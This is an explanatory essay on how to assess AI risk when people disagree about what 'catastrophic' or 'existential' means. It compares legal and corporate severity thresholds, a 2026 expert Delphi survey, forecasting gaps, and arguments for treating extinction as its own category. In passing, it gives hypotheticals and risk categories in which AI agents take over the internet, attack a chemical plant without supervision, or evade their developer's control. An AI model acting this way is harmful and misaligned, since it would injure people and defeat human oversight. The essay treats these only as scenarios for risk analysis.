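# Assessing AI risk without first agreeing on what counts as catastrophic or existential

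## What a risk assessment decides, and where the labels came from

A risk assessment is an organized attempt to work out what harm something could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. For an artificial intelligence (AI) system, people use one to decide whether to build the system, whether to release it, what limits to put on its use, and whether to withdraw it if trouble appears later. The person deciding may be an executive at the company that trains the system or an official who regulates the company. Holding the system back has drawbacks and risks too. Kaplan and Garrick (1981) started from that point in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They argued that people cannot avoid risk in life and can only choose between risks, so they need each risk stated clearly enough to weigh against the costs and benefits of every option.

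Arguments about advanced AI often stall over which harms to call "catastrophic" or "existential", the field's two words for the largest harms, sometimes before anyone has traced how the harm would come about. These words are severity labels, which sort harms by size or permanence. Whether an assessment can go ahead without agreement on the labels depends on how much it relies on them.

### The parts of a risk

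A hazard is a source of possible harm. Kaplan and Garrick's example is the ocean, which is very risky to cross in a rowboat but much less so on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*, because the liner is a safeguard. They write the relation as risk = hazard ÷ safeguards, which is more a reminder than a formula, and conclude that people can make a risk as small as they like but never zero. Awareness is also a safeguard, because a driver who knows about a hole around the corner is safer than one who doesn't.

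Harm is the damage, such as a drowned passenger or a lost cargo, and severity is its size. A pathway is the chain of steps by which a hazard leads to harm (Kaplan and Garrick call it a scenario). For example, a storm gets up, a wave fills the rowboat, the rower cannot bail fast enough, and no ship is near. Any of those steps could turn out differently, so a traveler learns little from hearing that "the ocean is dangerous".

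Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, apply this distinction to AI. They argue that a model's abilities are sources of risk rather than risks themselves. A high score on a test of hacking skill is evidence about the hazard, but it doesn't show who would use the skill, against which target, or what would break.

Kaplan and Garrick reduce the analysis of any risk to three questions:

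1. What can happen?
2. How likely is it?
3. If it does happen, what are the consequences?

The answers form a list in which each line gives a pathway *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*. The risk *R* is the whole set of these triplets: R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1 to N. The list below, for one crossing by a liner, uses invented figures and assumes that at most one of the accidents happens per trip.

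| Pathway | Probability per crossing | Deaths | Probability of at least that many deaths | Probability × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passenger falls overboard | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.001021 | 0.001 |
| Fire spreads through the cabins | 1 in 50,000 | 50 | 0.000021 | 0.001 |
| The ship sinks | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

The fourth column adds up the probabilities, starting from the bottom row. Plotting these totals against deaths gives what Kaplan and Garrick call the risk curve. The last column sums to 0.003 expected deaths per crossing, and many engineers would take that figure as the risk. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter, gives probability multiplied by consequences as an often-used definition. The international safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which Touzet and colleagues quote, defines risk as a "combination" of the probability of harm and its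 severity, without specifying how to combine them.

Kaplan and Garrick think the product is misleading because it gives a rare disaster the same value as a frequent small accident, as in the three equal entries in the last column. They prefer to say that risk is probability *and* consequence. A ship's owner who saw only the figure 0.003 would not know whether to spend money on railings or on lifeboats.

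A severity label belongs only to the third column of that table. An owner and a passenger could disagree about whether a sinking is "catastrophic" without changing any of the figures. Their disagreement might matter once the table is filled in, if the label triggers a special rule for the bottom row.

Filling it in is harder for AI than for ships, because shipping has accident records and many of the feared AI events have never happened. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency, which is the outcome of repeated trials, from probability, which is a numerical measure of how confident someone is. For example, a probability of 0.632 is the confidence one has of drawing 632 or lower from a lottery basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. On their account, probability is needed exactly when data is thin, so having too little data is not a reason to avoid it.

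The drawback is that two people can look at the same hazard and see different risks. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles whose enemies put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He didn't know it was there, so he would have said that reaching inside wasn't risky. They also quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that two reasoners with the same total knowledge must assign the same probabilities. That is somewhat encouraging for people in a dispute, but nobody ever shares everything they know.

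No list of pathways is complete. Critics of an American study of nuclear reactor safety said they worried most about the accidents its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept the point and add a final line to the list, "other", with its own probability. They also reply that every alternative to a reactor has unlisted pathways, so incompleteness alone cannot settle the choice. This seems logically right, but it may be less reassuring for a new technology. Waiting keeps people closer to conditions they have already lived through, so it plausibly has fewer unlisted pathways.

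### Where the two labels came from

People worried about the end of humanity long before the current vocabulary existed. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) trace this worry through nineteenth-century fiction and then through the scientists of the nuclear age, whose 1955 Russell–Einstein manifesto warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. They date the research field itself only to the early 2000s. They find three "waves" of work within it that differ in their values, methods and definitions of the key terms, so disagreement over definitions is not unique to AI.

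The label "existential" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by scope, which can be personal, local or global, and by intensity. A risk is "endurable" if its victims can recover or cope, and "terminal" if they die or suffer irreversible damage to the life they could have led. A stolen car is personal and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are the global and terminal ones, where the outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

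Bostrom set the bar for existential risk high enough to exclude a conventional world war, a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years, and a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, though he insisted that "endurable" did not mean acceptable. Probability is a third dimension, separate from the grid, so the label doesn't indicate how likely a risk is.

Bostrom also claimed that ordinary risk management fails for this class of risk, because societies learned to handle disasters by trial and error and have had no practice with this kind. Trial and error is one way to answer Kaplan and Garrick's second question, how likely a scenario is, but their own method doesn't require it, at least in principle. Whether extinction differs in kind from other harms is a separate question.

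The term "global catastrophic risk" came into wider use through a 2008 book of that name, edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. The Future of Humanity Institute's web page for the book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, defines the category by example. An event that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage does not qualify, but one that kills 10 million or does $10 trillion of damage does, even if some region of the world escapes. The institute thought it unnecessary to draw a line within the thousandfold range between these examples. Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, gave the definition as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion "or more", which left no undecided range. Some laws and company policies have since set their own numerical thresholds.

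Twelve years after that book, the philosopher Toby Ord brought the first label to a general readership in *The Precipice* (2020). It defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", whether by extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, or an inescapable dystopia. Ord expressly excluded "new dark ages", however terrible. The wording is close to Bostrom's, but "humanity" replaces "Earth-originating intelligent life". If machines replaced people and flourished, that might not be a disaster at all under Bostrom's definition, but it might be under Ord's, depending on how widely one reads "humanity". Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* compares several other definitions that philosophers have proposed.

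In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta had not signed. "Extinction" is a plainer word than "existential", which is perhaps why so many people could sign. The statement doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction or how likely that is, so two people could sign it in good faith even if their estimates of the odds differed a hundredfold.

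### The labels in 2026

By the autumn of 2026 these words had reached national politics and securities law. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) recounts that in early September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, saying that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) could take over the entire internet and do at least hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

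President Trump answered on September 14 with posts calling "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a hoax and part of a "SICK conspiracy" that pleases only China, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an Associated Press report. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026) reports that he described the supposed hoax as robots marching into cities to get rid of everyone. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, took the milder view that the risks are overblown.

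This exchange was strange compared with Kaplan and Garrick's questions. Amodei had named a pathway, a period and a rough size of harm. Hundreds of billions of dollars falls between $10 billion and $10 trillion, a range the 2008 definition left unclassified, so we can't use that definition to decide whether the event would be a global catastrophe. Assessors can still ask whether agents could cause it and how likely it is. Trump's posts discussed the end of humanity and addressed the forecast about the internet only with the words "all other things bad".

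Six weeks later Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. In it the company warned that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misused or weaponized them or let them run with a high degree of autonomy. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for the rocket and AI company SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such extremes.

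That passage is a legal disclosure and should not be read as a risk assessment. The law requires companies to tell investors what could cost them money, and the warning joins the two labels with an "or", defines neither and gives no odds. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also reports Amodei's own estimate of 10% to 25% for the chance that AI destroys humanity, but that figure covers every pathway at once. Another warning that Nolan quotes from the filing is more useful to an assessor. It says that after a catastrophic AI incident, any single insurer, and potentially even the whole insurance industry, might be unable to cover the loss. Even without the word "catastrophic", this warning describes a level of harm that an actuary could try to express in dollars.

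Trump and Amodei disagree about what can happen and how likely it is. Bostrom, Ord and the 2008 book draw their boundaries at different levels of severity, which is a separate disagreement. Evidence about what AI agents can do bears on the first disagreement but not on the second. In a debate over whether AI is an "existential risk", people can easily argue about both without noticing which one is at issue.

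### Three families of methods, and two tests for them

Assessors use three broad methods. In pathway-based assessment, they trace the chains of steps from an AI system to a harm and judge each step, with or without numbers. With capability thresholds, they check whether a model has reached a level of ability at which its developer must add safeguards or stop. With expected-harm methods, which come from fields with longer experience of hazards, they multiply the probability of each possible outcome by its harm and add up the results.

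A developer can check a capability threshold by studying the hazard alone, but must answer all three of Kaplan and Garrick's questions to calculate expected harm. According to Touzet and colleagues, most public attempts to estimate AI risk have only measured capabilities, which leaves decision-makers without an estimate of how much harm AI could cause and how likely that harm is.

One test of any such method is tractability, meaning whether people can carry it out, and others can repeat it, with the evidence and time available. This is difficult for AI. Touzet and colleagues point to the lack of historical data and to outside researchers' poor access to the models. Even developers have no blueprint of a model's internal logic, because it comes from training rather than part-by-part design. A model's behavior in the laboratory may also be a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. Assessors therefore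 can't always give exact numbers, but they can use descriptive ratings or scores that represent those ratings. The British government's National Risk Register uses such scores to place pandemics and cyberattacks on one grid of likelihood and impact.

The other test is stakeholder agreement, meaning whether developers, governments, critics and the people who would bear the harm accept a method and its result. They can accept a result without sharing a vocabulary or an appetite for risk. Kaplan and Garrick say that their definitions had greatly reduced confusion and controversy "in the courtroom and elsewhere", though they were consultants describing their own tools. Touzet and colleagues leave the choice of how much risk to tolerate to policymakers and democratic deliberation, which they treat as a question that modelling the risk cannot settle.

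The two tests can conflict. A second laboratory can rerun a capability test in days, but a critic who doubts that the ability leads to any harm has no reason to find the score persuasive. A full model of the pathway from ability to harm, with a probability for every step, would address that objection, but the critic could then dispute each probability.

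## Writing harm in deaths, money and time to recover

A severity scale defines levels of harm in measurable units, such as deaths, money lost and time to recover. With a scale, an assessor can enter "60 deaths and $2 billion of damage" in the third column of Kaplan and Garrick's list without deciding whether that counts as "catastrophic". Whoever writes the scale must decide which kinds of harm to include, where each level starts, over what period to count harm, and when to attribute it to AI.

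### Choosing what to count

One of the broadest scales for harm from AI comes from a survey of 272 experts, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The scale has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, environmental damage, and harm to civil rights, democratic norms and privacy. MIT FutureTech, a research group behind the survey, has published the scale in full.

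California's law on advanced AI, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), covers far less. It counts deaths, serious injuries and property damage, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage under the act, however large. OpenAI's policy, by contrast, counts "economic damage", which would presumably include the losses from a factory standing idle for a month with nothing broken.

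The levels should leave no gaps between them, and each step up should be about as large in one column as in the next. The survey's scale has trouble with both. Its fourth level, "severe", covers a hundredfold range of financial losses ($100 million to $10 billion) but a ten-thousandfold range of deaths (about 100 to 1 million).

The period over which harm is counted matters as much as the amount. SB 53 counts harm from "a single incident". If a model helped fraudsters steal $10 million on each of 200 occasions, the thefts would total $2 billion but would not meet the act's $1 billion threshold. MIT FutureTech asked its experts how likely each level of harm was over five years, without limiting the question to one event. One anonymous panelist thought it would be extremely hard to keep the cost of biased AI decisions under $20 billion a year. Over five years that is $100 billion, where the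 survey's "catastrophic" level begins.

Time to recover is a separate measurement. Two blackouts might each kill 60 people, but one region could have its power back in a week while the other takes ten years to rebuild. To measure recovery, an assessor has to define an end point, such as the day electricity supply returns to its earlier level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a voluntary policy for severe risks, comes close to this idea by prioritizing harms that people would feel immediately or that nobody could feasibly remedy. Neither OpenAI nor California sets a recovery time in months or years.

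The hardest choice is how to attribute harm to a model. Under SB 53 a model must "materially contribute" to the harm, and the act excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. OpenAI asks whether the outcome is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021. A panelist in Saeri and colleagues' survey gave an example that shows why this kind of comparison is necessary. Doctors use a statistical formula to estimate kidney function, and some versions overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and die waiting. The panelist supposed that this causes dozens to hundreds of deaths a year. But if the alternative is an expensive blood test that those patients' insurance won't cover, it is unclear how many of the deaths the formula caused.

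A scale can specify which harm to count in one sentence, such as "Count only harm beyond what would have happened with the tools people used before." This measures marginal risk, the risk one model adds to what would exist without it. People who dislike the baseline can at least see what it is.

### What laws and companies count as catastrophic

SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

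The threshold changed during drafting. In an earlier version of the bill, it was more than 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Nobody seems to have derived the number 50 from a theory of catastrophe. A later Assembly analysis lists exceptions that legislators added, including those for publicly available information and share prices.

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's wording almost exactly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

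Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" by the reach of the most capable general-purpose models and their effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act gives no number of deaths or euros. The accompanying Code of Practice names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulating an election could therefore qualify even if it caused no deaths or physical damage.

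OpenAI has two thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework* reserves "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the California and EU laws, uses 50 deaths or $1 billion from a single incident, and notes that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. The higher threshold may not last, because Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026. OpenAI was still applying it on September 1, when it published *Path to Astra*, an assessment of its Astra model.

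Anthropic gives no figure for "catastrophic risk". A footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the term in its "plain meaning", gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples, and leaves statutory definitions to separate compliance documents. Another footnote offers a more useful yardstick, describing the weapons that concern the company as ones whose consequences could be comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, which killed millions of people.

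Plain meaning may be enough for a company's voluntary policy, but it would be harder to use in court. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. A judge applying that test would need to know what "imminent catastrophic risk" covers.

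In the British government's National Risk Register, the highest impact level begins above 1,000 deaths or at tens of billions of pounds.

To see how far these definitions differ, suppose an AI agent running without supervision breaks into the control system of a chemical plant in California and opens the valves. The release kills 60 people and destroys $2 billion of property.

| Scale or definition | Term | Deaths | Money | Does the event qualify? |
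|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50, including serious injuries | More than $1 billion of property | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | More than 50, including serious injuries | More than $1 billion of property | Yes, from January 2027, if the model has a link to New York |
| EU AI Act and Code | Systemic risk | No figure | No figure | Possibly; the totals don't settle it |
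| OpenAI, for legal compliance | Systemic risk | More than 50 | $1 billion of property | Yes |
| OpenAI, own framework | Severe harm | Thousands, including grave injuries | Hundreds of billions | No |
| UK National Risk Register | Highest impact level | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions of pounds | No |
| Anthropic | Catastrophic risk | No figure | No figure | Almost certainly not |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more | No; "severe" |

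In the last row, 60 deaths alone would rank as "substantial", the third level. MIT FutureTech told its experts to rate an event by the highest level that any kind of harm reached, so the $2 billion makes this one "severe".

Whether the event meets the California act's definition also depends on facts that the totals leave out. If a human hacker had directed the agent at every step, the attack would still have killed 60 people, but it would no longer count as conduct without meaningful human oversight. It would then fall outside the definition unless the model had also helped to create or release a chemical weapon or had evaded someone's control.

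An assessor who records the deaths, the damage, the pathway and the degree of supervision can work out most of these labels afterwards, but nobody can recover the figures from the label "catastrophic under California law" alone. A legal duty still needs a yes-or-no threshold. For example, when a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm, a developer must report the incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours under the New York act.

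### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Their 272 experts came from 37 countries and had either two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. About four in five worked in North America or Europe, and nine worked for a frontier AI company. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts (79%) finished all three.

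The experts rated 24 risks, from unfair discrimination to AI systems pursuing their own goals. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among the five levels of harm twice, first assuming "business as usual" and then assuming "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by companies and governments.

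Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. "Dangerous capabilities" was highest at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%, power centralization at 18.0% and competitive dynamics between developers at 16.6%. With pragmatic mitigations, the first two fell to 12% and competitive dynamics fell to 7%. Five risks stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and unemployment, and all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

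These percentages are averages, which can hide disagreement. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 91%, the mean is 10%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, which these percentages measure. The study set no test of consensus for it. Saeri and colleagues also warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% mark. The estimate for false information is 12.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 18.1%, which includes 10%.

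They did test for consensus on two other questions: who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. Consensus required at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and a majority to match the median. They defined that majority as more than 60% in the paper's methods section but more than 50% in its supplement. Consensus was common at the extremes of the scale. The experts reached it in 81% of the cases where the median answer was "extremely vulnerable" but in only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". They mostly saw AI users and the public as the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments as the most responsible.

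MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's summary of the study for general readers, gives the 18 risks and the 10% in its first takeaway but doesn't say what level of harm counts as catastrophic until further down the page. A reader who assumed the word meant near-extinction would badly misread the experts' result.

### Why forecasting tournaments gave lower odds

In forecasting tournaments, people assign probabilities to future events, usually with some reward for accuracy or good arguments. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasts from tournaments that defined a catastrophe as at least about 800 million deaths, roughly a tenth of humanity. Those forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. A 10% estimate is about 29 times the top of that range and 1,000 times the bottom.

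The different death thresholds could, in principle, account for the whole gap. Anything that kills 800 million people also kills at least 1 million, so one person can believe both numbers without contradiction. How far apart they should be depends on how quickly large events become rarer. If the chance of an event with at least a given death toll falls by a factor of ten each time the toll rises tenfold, moving the threshold from 1 million deaths to 800 million divides the probability by 800, and 10% becomes about 0.01%. If the chance falls only by a factor of about three per tenfold step, as it would for a hazard more prone to extreme outcomes, 10% becomes about 0.35%. These two results happen to match the ends of the tournament range.

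This arithmetic shows only that the definition could be enough. It also treats the 10% as a forecast about deaths, but an expert could put points in the top box for a $100 billion loss or a worldwide collapse of democracy, even if nobody died. These other outcomes widen the difference between the definitions and make a clean comparison impossible.

Saeri and colleagues also cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss, which is much closer to their own definition. They say their estimates are within a factor of ten of those from forecasting platforms. This is some evidence that much of the difference between risk estimates comes from differing definitions, though a factor of ten is still a large disagreement.

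Several other things differ:

- **The people.** Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk, some of whom nominated themselves. They acknowledge that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with good track records do.
- **The date.** The main tournament report is from 2023, and AI systems had become far more capable by the time the Delphi panel answered.
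- **The question.** The tournament figures cover AI catastrophes as a whole, while each Delphi figure covers one risk out of 24. This makes the gap harder to explain, since the chance of any AI catastrophe must be at least as high as the chance of one particular kind.
- **The answer format.** People who divide points among labeled boxes tend to leave something in every box. Five boxes with equal shares would give "catastrophic" 20%.

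The answer format may affect the estimates. The panel gave exposure to toxic content at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even with mitigations, although one panelist wrote that toxic content alone was unlikely to cause one within five years.

To separate these causes, a researcher could ask both groups the same question with several death thresholds, such as 1,000, 1 million and 800 million, and leave money out. If the groups still disagreed at every threshold, their disagreement would be about AI rather than about what the word means.

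### Whether the death line matches the money line

Most of these definitions join deaths and money with an "or", which implies that the two amounts are about equally bad. One way to check this is to use the value of a statistical life, a standard figure in US regulation for the total amount people would pay to prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would pay $13 million in total to save one life on average. US agencies currently use around $13 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of safety rules. The figure measures how people trade money against small risks, not what a person is worth.

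At that rate 50 deaths equal $0.65 billion, fairly near California's $1 billion. One million deaths equal $13 trillion, which is 130 times the survey's line of $100 billion. Dividing each money line by its death line gives the rate that each definition implies:

| Definition | Deaths | Money | Implied dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own framework | Thousands | Hundreds of billions | About $100 million |
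| California and New York | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) | 10 million | $10 trillion | $1 million |
| Saeri and colleagues | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The survey's scale puts a financial loss equivalent to about 7,700 deaths at the same level as the death of a million people. The lines don't have to match perfectly. Regulators designed the $13 million figure for small changes in risk, and it may not hold for the death of a tenth of a country. A huge financial loss can also kill people indirectly, for example through lost medical care. But a factor of 130 is hard to explain that way.

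The mismatch probably affects the results. The scale describes its top level of financial loss as "economic collapse", yet the threshold of $100 billion is less than a tenth of 1% of what the world produces in a year. Americans earn more than $12 trillion a year in wages and salaries, so a 1% drop lasting one year would exceed that threshold. An 11% chance that unemployment causes a "catastrophe" by 2030, even with mitigations, is much easier to understand if some experts were thinking of financial losses.

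The scale also has a gap. "Severe" financial loss ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" loss begins at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss has no level. The property damage column has the same gap. Saeri and colleagues explain that the top level began at $10 billion in their draft. Six experts who tested it thought this was too low, partly because some of the listed harms already cost more than that every year. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of "severe" at $10 billion, because a sixth level would have made the survey more tiring. They could have extended "severe" to $100 billion without adding a level. With the gap, two experts who both expected a $50 billion loss might have put their points in different levels.

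The illustrative scale below avoids both problems. Each level starts where the previous one ends and is a hundred times larger in both deaths and money. The scale equates one death with $13 million throughout. Recovery time has its own column because there is no rate for converting it into deaths or money.

| Level | Deaths | Money lost | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 99 | $13 million to $1.3 billion | Under a month |
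| 2 | 100 to 9,999 | $1.3 billion to $130 billion | A month to a year |
| 3 | 10,000 to 999,999 | $130 billion to $13 trillion | One to ten years |
| 4 | 1 million or more | $13 trillion or more | Over ten years, or never |

The chemical release would score 1 for deaths and 2 for money, and an assessor should report both. If the works reopened after three years, the release would also score 3 for recovery. The money column becomes less useful near the top of the scale. Ten million deaths convert to $130 trillion, which is more than the world produces in a year and more than anyone could pay or insure.

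### Harms that resist counting

Some of the harms people fear most from AI have no natural unit of measurement. When Saeri and colleagues asked all their experts to pick their three greatest concerns, 23.5% chose power centralization and 21.6% chose the loss of a shared sense of reality. California's definition would exclude both unless they also led to deaths, injuries or property damage.

The survey's scale describes such harms in words but ranks them strangely. Election interference appears under "minor", alongside a loss of $10,000 to $1 million. The breakdown of democratic institutions and an authoritarian takeover appear under "severe", one level below a $100 billion loss. Many people who have lived under a dictatorship would reverse that order. Saeri and colleagues concede that permanent authoritarian rule might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million, and they suggest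 a separate study to agree on a scale.

Assessors can count parts of these harms without putting a money value on them. For a loss of democracy, they could record how many people lost an effective vote, how many years passed before the next free election, and whether courts could still overturn the government's decisions. For privacy, the survey's scale already measures harm by the number of people whose data leaked, with steps at 1,000 and 1 million. These figures leave out a lot, including fear and humiliation, but people with opposing politics could check them. How many lost votes equal one death is a question of values, and a scale that records each kind of harm separately leaves that question to decision-makers.

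A risk can also seem minor because a survey has no column for the harm it would cause. The survey included the welfare of AI systems among its 24 risks, but none of its ten kinds of harm applied to an AI system. Experts were told to adapt the column for human and civil rights, which many found difficult. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts and cautioned that its low ratings do not show that experts thought it unimportant.

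## When extinction needs its own entry

On the illustrative scale above, 1 million deaths and 8 billion deaths both score 4, as do a twelve-year recovery and no recovery at all. An assessor who used only those scores could not distinguish a regional disaster from human extinction. Whether that matters depends on whether extinction is a different kind of harm or just the largest one.

### The case for a separate entry

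The best-known argument comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for a billion more, so the survivors of the first war could still have most of human history ahead of them.

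With 8 billion people alive, a war that kills everyone kills only 80 million more than a war that kills 99% of people. Parfit's argument therefore rests on the people who would never be born. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), a critique of the field by two of its researchers, cites a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity stays on Earth. That is more than a million for each person now alive. For anyone who gives them even a little weight, the last 80 million deaths matter more than all the others combined.

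A person who gives them no weight still has a reason to treat extinction separately. Bostrom's point about trial and error applies most strongly to extinction, because it leaves nobody to change the rules or discover that an assessment was wrong. Other losses, including every individual death, are also permanent, but they leave survivors who can learn from them.

Claims of extinction also need more evidence than claims of other disasters. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live in scattered places and varied conditions, so even an unprecedented global disaster would not necessarily kill everyone. An assessor who claims that a disaster would cause extinction has to explain why efforts to intervene, survive and adapt would all fail. People who doubt that AI could cause extinction should therefore want a separate entry, so that evidence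 of a terrible disaster isn't counted as evidence of extinction.

### The dispute over "existential"

"Existential" covers more than extinction. Greaves gives the examples of a nuclear war that leaves a small population at subsistence level for good, and a world dictatorship that nobody can ever remove. To include such cases, philosophers often define the category by how much of the future's value an event destroys. In simplified notation, one of Greaves's versions counts an event C as an existential catastrophe if

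E(V) − E_C(V) > α × [E(V) − E_X(V)]

E(V) is the expected value of the future as things stand, E_C(V) is its expected value if C happens, and E_X(V) is its expected value if humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly. C counts if it destroys more than a fraction α of the expected value that extinction would destroy. Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

Suppose a world dictatorship wipes out all of the future's value unless someone overthrows it, in which case all of the value returns. If the chance of overthrow is 1%, the dictatorship destroys 99% of the expected value and qualifies whether the threshold is 50% or 90%. If the chance is 30%, it destroys 70% and qualifies only at the 50% threshold.

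Two assessors can apply this formula only if they agree on what makes a future valuable. Greaves acknowledges that philosophers disagree about whether extinction would be very bad. Some moral theories judge an outcome by how it affects particular people, and it is unclear whether these theories count the absence of future generations as a loss. Some philosophers give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. Others think humans do so much harm to animals that early human extinction would be an improvement. If they are right, the formula uses the wrong benchmark.

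Cremer and Kemp object that the usual definitions contain a set of values, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". It combines the hope that technology will turn people into something better, the view that more total well-being is always better, and a strong priority for the far future. Under Bostrom's later definition, failing to reach "technological maturity" is an existential catastrophe. A billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress would then belong in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp suspect few people would agree, and want surveys and public deliberation to find out.

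They also find the definitions too vague for anyone to repeat an assessment. The definitions don't specify how much potential humanity must lose or how likely the loss must be to last. Journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's 1-in-6 estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction, although Ord's category is much wider.

These objections to "existential" are strong, but they apply much less to "extinction". Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would want to avoid extinction, and they propose studying its probability separately from its ethics. An assessor can record whether everyone dies without any theory of humanity's potential. Greaves doubts that purely descriptive wording helps, because people with different values may agree on which events count and still disagree about how bad they are. But agreeing on which events count would be progress for a risk assessment,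 since both sides could at least fill in the same table.

Cremer and Kemp also argue that nobody understands societies well enough to separate the catastrophes that could lead to extinction from those that couldn't. Narrower wording doesn't fully answer this objection. If funders care only about the first kind, they may neglect a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity and leaves the rest less able to survive the next disaster. An assessor can reduce this danger by adding an entry for extinction and keeping all the others.

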